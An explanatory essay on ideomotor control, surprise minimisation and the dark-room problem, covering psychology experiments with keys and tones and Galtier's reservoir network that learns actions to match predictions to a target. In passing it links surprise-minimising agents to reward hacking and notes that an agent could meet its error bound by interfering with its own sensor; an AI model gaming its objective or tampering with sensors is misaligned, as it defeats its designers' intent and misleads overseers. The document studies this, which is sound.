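# Ideomotor control, the dark-room problem and reward hacking

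## Background: predicting, acting and learning

In ideomotor control, an animal, person or machine chooses an action by anticipating the sensations that action would produce. Psychologists developed the idea to explain voluntary action, and engineers have since built it into machines. For example, *Ideomotor feedback control in a recurrent neural network* (Galtier, 2018) describes a network from 2014 that learns to predict its incoming signals and learns actions that make those predictions match a target.

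Such an agent learns everything through its own predictions, which are internal to it. If its training depends only on how well those predictions agree with something else, what makes it act well in the world? According to an old objection, an agent that aims to avoid surprise would do best to sit in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens. That failure may be related to reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing what its designers wanted.

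### The loop of observation, prediction and action

A machine that controls a bedroom heater reads a thermometer every minute and picks a heater setting. The setting and the weather both affect the room's temperature before the next reading. Researchers describe almost every artificial agent with a loop of this kind. *Scaling to Adapt* (Yan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that chooses actions to accomplish a task, and its environment as the world or simulator with which it interacts. An observation is whatever the agent's sensors deliver, and it usually leaves something out. A single thermometer reading doesn't show that the bedroom window is open, but a run of falling readings while the heater is on would suggest it, so memory helps. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a policy as a mapping from the history of observations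 and actions, together with the task, to probabilities for the next action. An ordinary thermostat has a very simple policy. It needs only the latest reading, and it turns the heater on when that reading is below 20 degrees.

Prediction adds a step between acting and observing. Suppose the machine predicts a reading of 18 degrees, the thermometer then shows 16, and the owner wants 21. The prediction error, the difference between the input the agent predicted and the input it received, is 2 degrees. The target, the input the agent should bring about, is 21 degrees. The motor error, the difference between the prediction and the target, is 3 degrees. The actual reading is 5 degrees below the target. A target can also be a sequence of inputs over time, such as 17 degrees overnight and 21 from seven in the morning.

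A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program works out whether raising or lowering each weight would shrink the network's error, then changes the weight slightly in that direction. After many examples the errors become small, at least on inputs that resemble the training data.

A world model is a learned predictor of what the agent will observe, given what it has observed and done. For the bedroom, one line might be enough:

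next reading = a × current reading + b × heater setting + c

Fitting this model means finding the values of a, b and c that minimize the squared errors of its one-step-ahead predictions on past data. Zhu traces the method to system identification, the branch of engineering that uses records of a system to estimate how it behaves. Current world models use neural networks and camera images, and many predict a compressed description of the next image instead of its pixels.

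The number b matters most for control, because it gives the effect of the agent's own action. The survey *World Models* (2026) treats predicting this effect as one of the properties that distinguish a world model from a generic predictor, because a model with this property can be used to answer questions such as "What would happen if I turned left instead of right?" However, a system can generate a convincing video of a robot arm lifting a cup and still get the effect of each motor command wrong. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) therefore does not count a plausible predicted future as evidence of faithful control or usefulness for decisions.

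An agent needs more than a world model to choose actions. In Yan and colleagues' navigation tasks, a planner proposes sequences of actions and the model predicts where each would lead. A separate network then estimates how far each predicted outcome is from an image of the goal. The agent carries out the first action of the best sequence, takes a new observation and plans again.

### Surprise and entropy

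Differences between thermometer readings can be measured in degrees, but many inputs have no natural distance between them. Surprise, a more general measure, is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to what the agent then observed. It is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2.

If a light is always off and a model gives "off" a probability of 1, each observation carries 0 bits of surprise. If a fair coin decides each evening whether the light is on, and the model gives each outcome a probability of one half, each observation carries 1 bit. Entropy is the average surprise when the model's probabilities are correct, so it is 0 bits for the first light and 1 bit for the second. If a light has a one-in-ten chance of coming on each evening, "on" carries about 3.3 bits and "off" about 0.15, so the entropy is about 0.47 bits.

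Surprise depends on the model as well as on the light. If an observer of the coin-flip light wrongly gives "on" a probability of 0.9, the average surprise is about 1.74 bits. Learning the true odds lowers it to 1 bit, and further learning can't lower it more because the coin is unpredictable. An agent that can act can also tape the switch in the off position, which lowers the average to 0 once its model has learned that the light stays off. The average surprise under a learned model is never less than the entropy of what the agent encounters, and the two are equal when the model is accurate. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019), a method for training agents to seek familiar situations, relies on this relation.

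Surprise also depends on what information the model can use. A light that is on every other evening has an entropy of 1 bit per evening if the model uses only how often each state occurs, but zero if it also uses the previous evening's state. A regular, busy routine can therefore be wholly unsurprising to one agent and quite surprising to another.

Prediction error and surprise are closely related. If a model spreads its probability in a bell curve of fixed width around its forecast, surprise equals a constant plus a multiple of the squared prediction error, so lowering one lowers the other. If the model can also adjust the width, surprise depends on both the error and the width. With a forecast of "18 degrees, give or take 10", for example, an error of 5 degrees adds little surprise.

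### What actions can be trained to do

An engineer who wants the bedroom machine to learn its actions must pick a quantity for those actions to improve.

Suppose the engineer trains them to reduce the prediction error by making the input match the forecast. If the forecast is 18 degrees and the reading is 16, a little heat removes the error, but a forecast of 16 and no heat would have worked just as well. The calculation doesn't include the 21 degrees the owner wants, and because the predictor is learning too, the machine can end up with perfect forecasts in a room at 9 degrees. Such an agent acts well only if its forecasts favour good outcomes from the start. Active inference, a theory on which perception and action both reduce surprise relative to the agent's model, provides for this through prior preferences, which are outcomes that the model predicts in advance and that serve as the agent's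 goals. If the machine's model keeps predicting 21 degrees whatever the evidence, there will be surprise to reduce until the thermometer shows 21.

The motor error is the gap between the prediction and a given target. Training actions to reduce it uses the owner's target temperature but not the thermometer reading. Galtier states explicitly that the rule that trains actions in his network makes no reference to the incoming signals, and he calls the effect on the world "simply a byproduct". By this measure, the machine succeeds when it predicts 21 degrees, even if the room is at 16. Low motor error corresponds to a warm room only if a separate learning process keeps the prediction close to the input.

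In an older method, much depends on which error the designer uses. Jordan and Jacobs, in *Learning to Control an Unstable System with Forward Modeling*, first describe a general procedure in which a network learns to predict the results of commands, and a controller then learns through it. The controller's error is the difference between the target and the actual result, and the predictor is used only to work out which change of command would reduce that error. A flawed predictor may suggest the wrong change, but success is still measured by the actual result. For their own experiment, balancing a pole on a moving cart, they used the prediction itself as the error. The network estimated the inverse of the time until the pole would fall or the cart would reach the end of its track, so an output of zero meant "never", and training changed the controller to push that output towards zero. The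 controller learned to balance the pole in 18 of 20 runs. The predictor had to keep learning alongside the controller, because every change in the controller changed what the predictor had to predict.

A reward is a number that grades what happens, and it requires no forecast. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy that maximizes the expected total reward. The engineer might give the machine one point for every minute the temperature stays between 20 and 22 degrees. As Zhu notes, some agents learn a world model and plan with it, while others learn directly from experience which actions earn reward. How well the agent then acts depends on how closely the points match what the owner wants.

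Mathematics alone does not separate these aims, because any quantity an agent minimises becomes a reward when its sign is reversed. Berseth and colleagues use negative surprise, the logarithm of the probability that the agent's model gives to each new state, as the reward in standard reinforcement learning. Conversely, Galtier suggests that his network could pursue rewards if one input neuron fired only when a reward arrived and the network learned actions that increased that neuron's activity. The aims differ in what the reward depends on. A machine rewarded for keeping a room at 21 degrees gets the same point for each minute at that temperature, whatever it expected. A reward for low surprise depends on the agent's own model, which changes with experience, so the agent can get more reward by changing the room or by getting used to it.

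### Accurate predictions and good actions

In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026), Che, Yan and colleagues tested whether an agent that learns to predict well also acts well. They trained a small language model with 7 billion parameters to predict the next observation in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, and rewarded it according to how similar its prediction was to the true observation. For comparison, they trained one copy on wrong answers, which were real observations from other moments of the game, and another on rewards set by a coin flip. Every version then played the game with a list of the available actions in view.

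| Training | Correct predictions | Tasks solved on a single attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True next observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Wrong next observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Coin-flip rewards | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Compared with training on true answers, training on wrong ones more than halved prediction accuracy but lowered single-attempt success by less than 3 percentage points. Without the list of actions, the model trained on wrong answers did better than the one trained on true answers, 14.5% against 9.0%. Most of the improvement must have come from something other than knowledge of the game. Che and colleagues found that the trained models weighed alternative actions more often and spent far fewer steps going in circles. A rise in an agent's success after prediction training is therefore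 weak evidence that better prediction caused it. The result concerns one small model, however, and true answers did help a little when the list was provided, so it hardly shows that prediction is useless.

Yan and colleagues found a similar gap in agents that plan with a world model. In one of their simulated worlds, training error kept falling as computation increased, but with the most computation the agents became worse at reaching goals under unfamiliar combinations of rules. Their predictions for those combinations also became worse, so the problem was partly overfitting and partly difficulty in judging how close a predicted outcome was to the goal.

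A small prediction error can also go with poor control for a more basic reason. Jordan and Jacobs point out that their controller's action is a function of the current state, so the action gives the predictor no information beyond what the state already contains. The predictor could be completely wrong about the action's effect and still forecast well. Similarly, if the bedroom heater always comes on below 18 degrees and only then, the machine cannot tell from the records what the heater does and what a cold room does on its own. To learn the difference, it has to try something it would not otherwise do.

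### Self-confirming behaviour and self-fulfilling predictions

Behaviour is self-confirming when it keeps an agent from meeting evidence that would correct its predictions. For example, a diner has one bad meal at a restaurant, decides that the food there is always bad, and never goes back. The cook may have left the following week, but the diner will see nothing that corrects the belief.

The term comes from game theory. Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, define it as a situation in which each player responds as well as possible to beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play. The beliefs may be wrong about moves that nobody makes. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, credits Pierpaolo Battigalli with introducing the same concept independently in 1987. Formenti also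 extends the concept and proves that, in the extended version, more informative feedback shrinks the set of outcomes that can persist in equilibrium. A friend who still eats at the restaurant would give the diner that kind of feedback.

A self-fulfilling prediction, by contrast, helps to cause the outcome it predicts. For example, a rumour spreads that petrol stations will run dry by the weekend, drivers queue to fill their tanks, and by Saturday the pumps are empty, as predicted. One can tell the two cases apart by asking what would have happened without the prediction. The petrol would have lasted, while the restaurant's food would have been the same.

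One agent can do both at once. Suppose the bedroom machine's world model has b at zero, meaning that the heater has no effect, and the machine is penalised for using electricity. It forecasts a cold night and leaves the heater off, and the night is cold. The forecast was self-fulfilling, because the machine would have heated the room if it had predicted that heating would warm it. Its belief about the heater is false, but its forecasts stay accurate as long as it leaves the heater off, so it could discover the mistake only by turning the heater on.

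## The ideomotor principle: choosing a movement by its expected effect

People, like the bedroom machine, have to learn what their movements do before they can use them. According to the ideomotor principle, when someone wants light in the hall, they think of the hall lit up, and the thought brings back the finger movement that lit it before. Philosophers and physiologists proposed this in the nineteenth century. Psychologists have tested it extensively since the late 1990s, mostly in experiments where pressing keys produces tones, and some of the strictest tests have found no effect. Active inference includes a version of the principle in which the brain moves a limb by predicting how the movement will feel.

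### Origins of the idea

The English physiologist William Carpenter wrote about ideomotor action in 1852 to explain why dowsing rods and pendulums move, which spiritualists considered supernatural. As Shin, Choe and Kwon recount in *Strong evidence for ideomotor theory* (2023), Carpenter thought people holding these objects move them without meaning to, because a dominant idea controls their muscles while the will is idle.

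In Germany, others were trying to explain ordinary deliberate movement. People know what they intend and can see what happens, but they aren't aware of how the intention leads to the result. In 1852 the philosopher Hermann Lotze proposed that people first notice how they respond to certain situations, and later reproduce a response by imagining the situation that used to trigger it. A child who stands up when a parent says "stand up" could later do it alone by silently repeating the order. In 1861 the physiologist Emil Harless proposed that people instead imagine the effects of a movement, so the child would stand up by imagining how the room looks from standing height.

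The usual form of the ideomotor principle is Harless's, but Lotze's version may describe people at least as well. *Are freely chosen actions generated by stimulus codes or effect codes?* (Janczyk, Naefgen and Kunde, 2020) compared the two with 32 participants. A square above or below the centre of a screen told participants whether to press a button once or twice, and their response then made a square appear on the left or right. In other trials they could choose either response, and afterwards they marked where they thought a barely visible square had been. When there had been no square, they tended to mark a spot in the direction of the square that normally called for the response they had just chosen, as Lotze's account would predict. They also leaned towards the square that normally followed that response, but less strongly, perhaps because only the first square mattered for the task.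 Janczyk and colleagues suggest that people may represent an action as a change from one situation to another.

William James made the principle famous. *William James and British thought* describes how he read Carpenter and decided that ideomotor action was more than a curiosity. James came to believe that ideas naturally lead to movement, so the thing to explain was why some don't. In 1890 he wrote that the idea of a movement's sensory effects becomes "an immediately antecedent condition to the production of the movement itself". He supposed that higher parts of the brain constantly hold back the lower ones, which would explain how people can think of jumping into a river without doing it.

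Experimental psychologists then neglected the theory for decades. Eichfelder, Franz and Janczyk (2023), in *Is there hierarchical generalization in response-effect learning?*, credit Anthony Greenwald with rediscovering it in 1970. In 2001 Bernhard Hommel and three colleagues built it into their theory of event coding, which holds that the brain uses the same codes for events it perceives and events it plans to bring about. Hearing a tone and intending to produce it would activate some of the same codes. The philosopher Wanja Wiese points out in *Action Is Enabled by Systematic Misrepresentations* that Hommel and his colleagues expressly left out the later processes that control the muscles.

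### Learning a link and using it backwards

The theory describes two stages. In the first, a person makes a movement, often by chance, and perceives what follows. If the same effect keeps following, the person forms a link between movement and effect that works in both directions. In the second stage, when the person wants the effect, anticipating it activates the movement.

Herbort and Butz (2012), in *Too Good to be True?*, turned these stages into a small neural network that learns to throw a ball to different heights. It has one node for each strength of throw and one for each height. During practice it makes throws at random, and each time throw *i* reaches height *j*, it adds one to the weight of the link between them. After practice,

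w(i, j) = the number of times throw *i* has reached height *j*

The network practises without reward or correction. To reach a chosen height, it activates the node for that height and makes the throw with the largest weight, breaking ties at random. This is the strong form of ideomotor theory, in which an anticipated effect activates a movement directly, without planning.

With only a few possible throws, the network needed about as much practice as people need in simple laboratory tasks. It learned more slowly when it also made irrelevant movements, such as tapping a foot, because it linked these to the height of the ball too. Like people, it had trouble with delayed effects. It had the most trouble with goals that required several movements in the right order. In a task with 12 arm positions, the network reached about 90% of its goals after 10,000 practice trials. A version that could plan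 by chaining links it had already learned did better after 200 trials. Herbort and Butz conclude that direct activation may be enough for simple movements but not for long sequences.

The network also has to try each throw at least once before it can use that throw reliably. A person who learned only this way could get stuck in self-confirming behaviour, like the machine that never turned on its heater.

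### Experiments with keys and tones

Birgit Elsner and Bernhard Hommel published the best-known test of the two stages in 2001. In the first phase, participants pressed a left or a right key as they pleased. One key always produced a low tone and the other a high tone, and the experimenters told participants that the tones were irrelevant. In the second phase, the tones came first. One group had to respond to each tone with the key that had produced it, and another group with the opposite key. The first group responded faster. In further experiments, participants could press either key after each tone, and more often than chance they chose the key that had produced that tone.

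However, these participants heard a tone without necessarily wanting one. The results are relevant to voluntary action only if hearing an effect activates the same codes as anticipating it.

Wilfried Kunde published an experiment in the same year that does not depend on that assumption. Participants saw a colour and pressed the corresponding key in a row of four, and each press made a mark appear at one of four positions across the screen. They responded faster when the position of the mark matched the position of the key. The mark appeared only after the press, so participants seem to have anticipated it while preparing their response. Kunde's result shows that expected effects influence how quickly people act. It is weaker evidence that expected effects determine which action people select, because the colour had already determined which key was correct.

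Further evidence comes from what people perceive while they prepare to act. *Investigating Ideomotor Cognition with Motorvisual Priming Paradigms* (Thomaschke, 2012) reviews studies in which planning a left or right keypress made it harder to identify an arrow pointing the same way. Thomaschke interprets this as a sign that planning a left keypress occupies the code for "left", making it less available for perception. This interference would be hard to explain if planning used no perceptual codes.

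### Is the link automatic?

Sun, Custers and colleagues (2020), in *Ideomotor Action*, tested whether people form these links without instructions, and whether the links then trigger movements automatically. In all four experiments, participants first chose between two keys that produced different tones, for 300 trials. The experimenters explained the connection between keys and tones to about half of the participants and did not mention the tones to the rest.

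The first experiment repeated one of Elsner and Hommel's free-choice tests with 47 participants. Those who had received no explanation chose the key that had produced the tone 61% of the time, and those who had received one did so 70% of the time, where chance would give 50%. But most participants were close to 50%, while a minority matched the key to the tone almost every time and two did nearly the reverse. If the tones were prompting movements automatically, most participants should have shown a modest bias. Sun and colleagues suspect that some participants deliberately used the tones to choose a key, because this was easier than making the random choices the instructions asked for.

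In the later experiments, participants could no longer choose which key to press. In the strictest test, they saw a ring with a gap and pressed the key on the side of the gap while one of the familiar tones played. If a tone activates the keypress that used to produce it, participants should press that key faster than the other one. Among 186 participants, the average difference was less than a fifth of a millisecond, in the opposite direction to the prediction. The data were 14 times more probable if there was no effect than if there was one of the expected kind. Yet in an earlier run of the same test, 91% of participants could correctly report which key had produced which tone.

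Sun and colleagues conclude that people learn spontaneously what their actions do, but that this knowledge may influence their decisions instead of triggering movements. They add that their experiments could have missed a real effect, because links between actions and their effects may need more than 300 trials to become automatic, and because a neutral tone is a poor substitute for the effects people care about in daily life. Other studies have found stronger results with rewarding effects, although explicit knowledge could have influenced those results too.

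Vogel, Rudolf and Scherbaum (2020) found in *The impact of the verbal instruction and task characteristics on effect-based action control* that the wording of a task also matters. After learning which keys produced which tones, 80 participants pressed one key for digits below five and another for digits above it, while an irrelevant tone played. The experimenters told half of them to press a particular key for each kind of digit, and the other half to produce a particular tone. Both instructions required the same movements, but only the group told to produce tones responded reliably more slowly when the irrelevant tone didn't match the correct key. In a second experiment, participants also had to use the tones to decide whether to respond at all. The difference was then much larger, but only if the keys kept producing their original tones. The link between movements and their effects therefore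 depends too much on how people understand the task to be as automatic as the strong theory requires.

### Replications since 2023

In 2023 Sarah Esser and colleagues reported that learned links between a movement and its effect extend to similar effects. If a key had produced a picture of a banana, people were faster to press it after seeing a banana or a pineapple. During the learning phase, however, a highlighted box showed participants which key to press before each picture appeared, so they could have linked the picture to the box instead of to their own movement.

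*An attempt to replicate action-effect learning and its generalization without stimulus-stimulus learning* (Ahrens, Liesefeld and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments. In the first, participants chose keys freely while learning, so there was no box to link to the picture. Seeing a picture later gave no advantage to the key that had produced it. In the second, the keys also kept producing pictures during the test, which should have strengthened the links, but participants became slower to press the matching key. The third experiment brought back the boxes, and the advantage returned, but it did not extend to similar pictures.

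The table gives average response times from this study and two earlier ones. In the "matching" trials, the correct key had produced the same tone or picture during learning.

| Experiment | Participants | Matching (ms) | Not matching (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues: rings, first run | 54 | 328 | 326 |
| Sun and colleagues: rings, larger run | 186 | 340 | 340 |
| Vogel and colleagues: "press the key", with tones after keypresses | 20 | 408 | 412 |
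| Vogel and colleagues: "produce the tone", with tones after keypresses | 20 | 413 | 424 |
| Vogel and colleagues: relevant tones, with the original tones after keypresses | 20 | 540 | 585 |
| Ahrens and colleagues: no boxes during learning | 30 | 355 | 354 |
| Ahrens and colleagues: no boxes, pictures continue | 30 | 370 | 353 |
| Ahrens and colleagues: boxes during learning | 57 | 435 | 448 |

Ahrens and colleagues think that links between boxes and pictures explain the 13-millisecond advantage in their last experiment. That experiment also had four keys instead of two, but they think this is unlikely to explain the advantage. The evidence against an effect in their first experiment fell just short of their own threshold for conclusive evidence. Their pictures appeared before the signal to respond, while in Elsner and Hommel's experiments the tone was the signal, so the new failures do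 not directly overturn the original result. They have no firm explanation for the reversal in the second experiment, but one possibility they raise is that people suppress a response more when its link to the picture is stronger.

Free-choice tests have also lost credibility. Several recent studies, including the one by Eichfelder and colleagues, found the same split, in which most participants chose more or less at random and a few closely followed the learned pairing.

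Other recent results favour the theory. In *Unintentional response priming from verbal action–effect instructions*, Damanskyy, Martiny-Huenger and Parks-Stamm (2022) asked people to memorise a statement that a certain action would have a certain effect. The participants then did a fast sorting task, and their responses were influenced when the effect appeared as an irrelevant detail. The two experiments had 41 and 349 participants. Damanskyy and colleagues (2023) found the influence again with 651 participants in *Associative Learning from Verbal Action-Effect Instructions*. These results support the idea that effects can activate actions without any intention to use them. They also suggest that people can learn the link between an action and its effect from a sentence, without the repeated experience that the standard account of the first stage describes.

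### Thorndike's objection and the rival explanations

The psychologist Edward Thorndike raised a more basic objection in 1913. He regarded ideomotor action as a kind of magical thinking, like the belief that damaging a doll injures the person it looks like. Even if the idea of a movement resembles the movement, he saw no reason why the resemblance should enable the idea to produce it.

The learning stage offers an explanation. In Herbort and Butz's network, the node for a height activates a throw because the two have occurred together, even though a height does not resemble a throw. This explanation depends on the evidence that people form such links and use them to act.

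Shin and colleagues argue that most of the evidence can be explained without an idea of an effect. In Kunde's experiment, a mark in the expected place might simply be better feedback, which improves performance in general. An object or tone perceived before the action might prompt the action directly, much as the sight of a handle prepares the hand to grasp. Psychologists call such an opportunity for action an affordance.

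To isolate the role of ideas, Shin and colleagues asked 22 students to judge whether a tone and a square on a screen had lasted a long or a short time, and to answer by pressing a left or right key. Nobody told the students how long to hold the key, or that the computer was recording this. The 21 students in the analysis held the key for 109 to 114 milliseconds after the three shortest of the six stimulus lengths, and for 138 to 144 after the three longest. The times jumped at the boundary between "short" and "long" rather than rising steadily with the length of the stimulus. Students also held the key longer when they mistook a short stimulus near the boundary for a long one. The jump disappeared when another group judged brightness instead of duration.

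The judgement "long" evidently affected the movement, since a direct response to the stimulus would not explain the jump. But the "idea" was an abstract category, not an expected sensation, as Shin and colleagues stress. The experimenters' rule also determined which key to press, so the idea changed how the students carried out an action without selecting it. *Strong evidence for ideomotor theory* therefore supports James's general claim that ideas influence movement more than it supports the narrower claim that people choose actions by anticipating their effects.

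### Predicted sensations as motor commands

Pfister, Janczyk and Kunde (2013) observed in *Action effects in perception and action* that ideomotor theory has much in common with the free-energy principle, the wider theory behind active inference, but that researchers rarely discussed the two together. Wiese combines them to fill two gaps in ideomotor theory. First, if thinking of a raised arm were enough to raise it, nobody could imagine raising an arm while sitting still. Second, someone about to raise an arm can feel that it is still down, which ought to count against the thought of a raised one.

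In active inference, the motor areas of the brain send the spinal cord a prediction of what the sensors in the muscles and joints will report, rather than sending the muscles commands in the usual sense. If the arm is not yet in the predicted position, there is a prediction error, and a reflex contracts the muscle until the error is gone. The prediction works like the setting on a thermostat, and the reflex like the heater. Because the prediction is also the target of the movement, reducing the error brings the arm to where the person wants it.

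The brain could also remove the error by giving up the prediction and accepting that the arm is still. Which of these happens depends on precision, a measure of how reliable the brain takes a signal to be. Mathematically, it is one divided by the variance of the signal. A simplified calculation shows why it matters. Suppose an arm rests on a table at height 0, the brain predicts a height of 10 centimetres, and it combines the two according to their precision:

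estimated height = (p × 10 + s × 0) / (p + s)

Here *p* is the precision of the prediction and *s* is the precision the brain gives to the senses. If *s* is nine times *p*, the estimate is 1 centimetre, so the prediction has little effect and the reflex barely moves the arm. If *s* is a ninth of *p*, the estimate is 9 centimetres, and the reflex can lift the arm towards it.

Before a movement, the brain has to give less weight to the evidence that the body is not moving. When a person only imagines a movement or watches someone else make one, the brain also gives less weight to the errors that drive the reflex, so the muscles stay at rest.

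### Wiese's argument that action requires error

Wiese argues that, on this account, people can act only because their brains misrepresent how precise signals from the body are. Just before a movement, the brain treats these signals as less precise, even though they have not become noisier.

Wiese regards the brain's false estimate of precision as useful in itself and calls it a systematically beneficial misrepresentation. Correcting the estimate would prevent the movement, because the evidence that the arm is still would overturn the prediction that it is moving. Many other false representations are only harmless side effects of something useful. A convex rear-view mirror, for example, makes cars look farther away than they are, and drivers accept this because the mirror shows more of the road. They would lose nothing if the distances could be corrected without narrowing the view.

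Another way to protect the prediction is to leave the senses at full weight and make the brain more confident in the prediction. Harriet Brown and colleagues simulated this in 2013. Their agent could move, but its precise sensory signals indicated less force than it had predicted, so it inferred that something outside was pushing against it. They compared this false inference to the delusions of people with schizophrenia. In Wiese's view, avoiding the first error this way therefore leads to a worse one.

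The prediction that the arm is moving is also false when the brain makes it. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy suggested to Wiese that this, too, is a useful misrepresentation, but Wiese leaves the question open. The prediction may be more like a desire, and someone who wants a cup of tea is not mistaken about whether they already have one. But in active inference the same representation also serves as the brain's estimate of where the arm is, and an estimate can be mistaken. In either case, the prediction comes true because it causes the arm to move.

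### Evidence from weakened sensations

If the brain gives less weight to the senses during movement, people should feel the effects of their own actions less strongly. In a 2003 experiment by Sukhwinder Shergill and colleagues, participants felt a force on a finger and tried to reproduce it. When they pressed directly with another finger, they pressed too hard, as if their own push felt weaker than it was. They were more accurate when they used a joystick to make a robot push. In a later study, people with schizophrenia overshot by less, which fits the suggestion that their brains do less to reduce the weight of sensory signals.

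An older theory can also explain the basic result. It holds that the brain does send motor commands, and that it uses a copy of each command to predict the sensations that will follow. People then feel an accurately predicted sensation less. In active inference, by contrast, movement weakens sensations whether or not they are predictable.

Some findings favour active inference on this point. While moving, people also feel an experimenter's touches less strongly, although a copy of their own motor command cannot predict those touches. In one study, the brain's response to tones that participants produced themselves weakened just as much when the tones were unpredictable.

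The evidence from tickling is less clear. Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and colleagues found in 1999 that people could tickle themselves more effectively when a robot delayed or altered their movements, as the older theory predicts. George Van Doorn and colleagues tested the same idea in 2015 with changes that participants did not notice, and found no difference. They suggested that participants in the first study had noticed the robot's interference and paid more attention to the sensation. In active inference, attending to a signal means giving it more weight, but the brain is also supposed to give the senses less weight during movement. Van Doorn and colleagues therefore had to add that the brain treats the robot as a separate, outside cause. Wiese accepts that this explanation may need further testing.

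Active inference explains more of these findings than the older theory does. But Wiese's argument depends on the claim that weakening sensations is what allows a movement to begin, and the finding that sensations are weaker during movement does not establish this.

### Where the wanted effect comes from

The ideomotor principle concerns how a wanted effect selects a movement, and does not explain why a person wants one effect rather than another. In Elsner and Hommel's experiments, the experimenters played the tones, and in Herbort and Butz's network, whoever runs the program picks the height. James held that ideas lead to movement unless something holds them back, but this does not explain which ideas occur to a person or which of them the brain allows to produce movement.

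The learned links between movements and their effects do not determine which effect to pursue. A child who has learned what a light switch does can use that knowledge to light the hall or to make it dark. In active inference, prior preferences can specify the desired outcome, while Galtier's network receives its target from outside.

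## A neural network that acts to make its predictions match a target

Galtier's network starts with no information about its environment and learns while it acts. Galtier described the design in 2014 and published it in *Biological Cybernetics* in 2015 as a proof of concept.

The network succeeds when its input equals the target. It has one learning rule for its predictions and another for its actions, but neither rule directly compares the input with the target.

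### A fixed reservoir with two learned outputs

The network is built around a reservoir, a group of 100 artificial neurons with fixed, random connections to one another. Each neuron responds to what the others did a moment earlier, so weighted sums of the reservoir's current activity can carry information about recent events. In this design, called an echo state network, only the weights in these sums are trained. This is fast and avoids the instability that often comes with training every connection in a network with loops.

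Galtier takes two weighted sums, or read-outs, from the reservoir. One is the prediction of the input and the other is the action. At each time step *t*, the network calculates:

reservoir: r(t) = (1 − lτ) r(t−1) + τ [R s(r(t−1)) + V v(t−1) + A a(t−1)]

prediction: p(t) = P r(t)

perception: v(t) = (1 − α) p(t) + α u(t)

action: a(t) = M r(t)

The input is u. The capital letters are tables of weights. R, V and A are random and stay fixed, while the network learns P and M. The function s limits the signals that neurons send one another to between −1 and 1. The numbers l and τ control how quickly activity fades and changes. In the experiments, each neuron keeps 90% of its activity at each step and adds 10% of what it receives. Perception blends prediction and input, in equal parts when α is 0.5, so a correct prediction makes perception identical to the input.

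The last term in the first line, A a(t−1), feeds the previous action back into the reservoir. Suppose a stronger action makes a room brighter one step later. By the time the network predicts the brightness, the reservoir already contains a trace of that action, so the prediction read-out can learn how the trace relates to the brightness.

### Two aims and a bound on the error

The network adjusts P to reduce the sum of squared prediction errors, and M to reduce the sum of squared motor errors:

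perceptive learning: choose P to minimise Σ |u(t) − P r(t)|²

motor learning: choose M to minimise Σ |z(t) − P r(t)|²

Here z is the target. M affects the second sum indirectly, through the actions, which change the reservoir. If only some of the network's inputs have targets, motor learning covers only those inputs.

Galtier justifies the split with the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route:

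|input − target| ≤ |input − prediction| + |prediction − target|

Suppose the bedroom machine predicts 20.5 degrees, the thermometer shows 20 and the target is 21. The prediction is 0.5 degrees from the input and 0.5 degrees from the target, and the input misses the target by the sum of these two errors, 1 degree. The input can never miss the target by more than this sum. This bound follows from arithmetic, so it holds in any environment and for any predictor, and it guarantees that the input is close to the target whenever both errors are small at the same moment. Similarly, the total squared distance between input and target is at most twice the combined value of the two sums of squared errors that the network minimises.

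The bound does not guarantee that learning will make either error small, and one small error is not enough, as when the machine predicts 21 degrees in a cold room. The two errors can also cancel out. If the prediction is 18 degrees and the room is at the target of 21, both errors are 3 degrees. The bound applies to the input, not to what the input is supposed to measure, so an agent could also satisfy it by interfering with its sensor.

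Galtier hopes that a network able to reproduce its input without seeing it would also be able to steer its environment. He compares this to Conant and Ashby's 1970 principle that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. But he needs the converse, that a good model makes a good regulator, which does not follow from the principle. As Jordan and Jacobs pointed out, a predictor can forecast well and still be wrong about what its own actions do.

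### How the network computes an action

Motor learning uses the fact that the next prediction has a part that depends on the current action and a part that does not:

p(t+1) = c(t) + g a(t), where g = τ P A

The first part, c(t), is what the network would predict if it took no action. It includes the fading activity of the reservoir, the signals between its neurons and the current perception. The number g is the amount by which one unit of action changes the prediction. The action that would bring the next prediction exactly onto the target is therefore

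(z(t+1) − c(t)) / g

If c is 3, the target is 4 and g is 0.5, the required action is 2. The network then adjusts M so that the reservoir's state produces this action. With several inputs or actions, g is a table of numbers, and Galtier replaces the division with a pseudoinverse, its nearest equivalent for tables.

This formula contains no measurement of what the action does to the environment. The number g depends on A, which is random and fixed, and on P, which the network has learned by predicting its input. The action's real effect can therefore influence g only through perceptive learning, and only a change in P can correct g if it is wrong. The current input does reach c(t) through perception, so the network can still respond to events as they happen.

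Galtier chose the reservoir's equation so that the action enters it by addition, which lets him use standard least-squares methods. The same choice limits the calculation to one step ahead, because over two steps the effect of the action passes through the function s and the problem is no longer linear.

### The greedy update

Ordinary least squares fits weights to a fixed set of data, but this network's weights help produce its data. With a different M, the network would have acted differently, received different inputs and passed through different reservoir states. Finding the weights that would have worked best so far would require rerunning the past with each candidate, which is impossible.

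Galtier uses a greedy update that, after each step, fits P and M to the recorded inputs and reservoir states as if these would have been the same under any weights. The update uses recursive least squares, which corrects the existing weights after each observation instead of repeating the whole fit.

The algorithm gives less and less weight to old data, which are misleading because the network behaved differently when they were collected. In the first experiments, each step reduced the weight of past prediction errors by 1% and of past motor errors by 10%. A prediction error from 100 steps earlier therefore counted about 37% as much as a new one, and a motor error from 10 steps earlier about 35%. The algorithm also penalises large network weights.

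Galtier does not prove that this works. He says greedy algorithms can reach a perfect solution in certain cases, and he uses simulations to show that his network is sometimes one of those cases. Other training methods are designed to account for a predictor's influence on its own data.

### Experiments in random environments

The first environments were themselves random networks of five neurons each. The controller acted on the five neurons and received a single weighted sum of their activity as input. Without control, one environment settled down, one oscillated and one diverged. The target was a sine wave between −1 and 1 that repeated every 100 steps.

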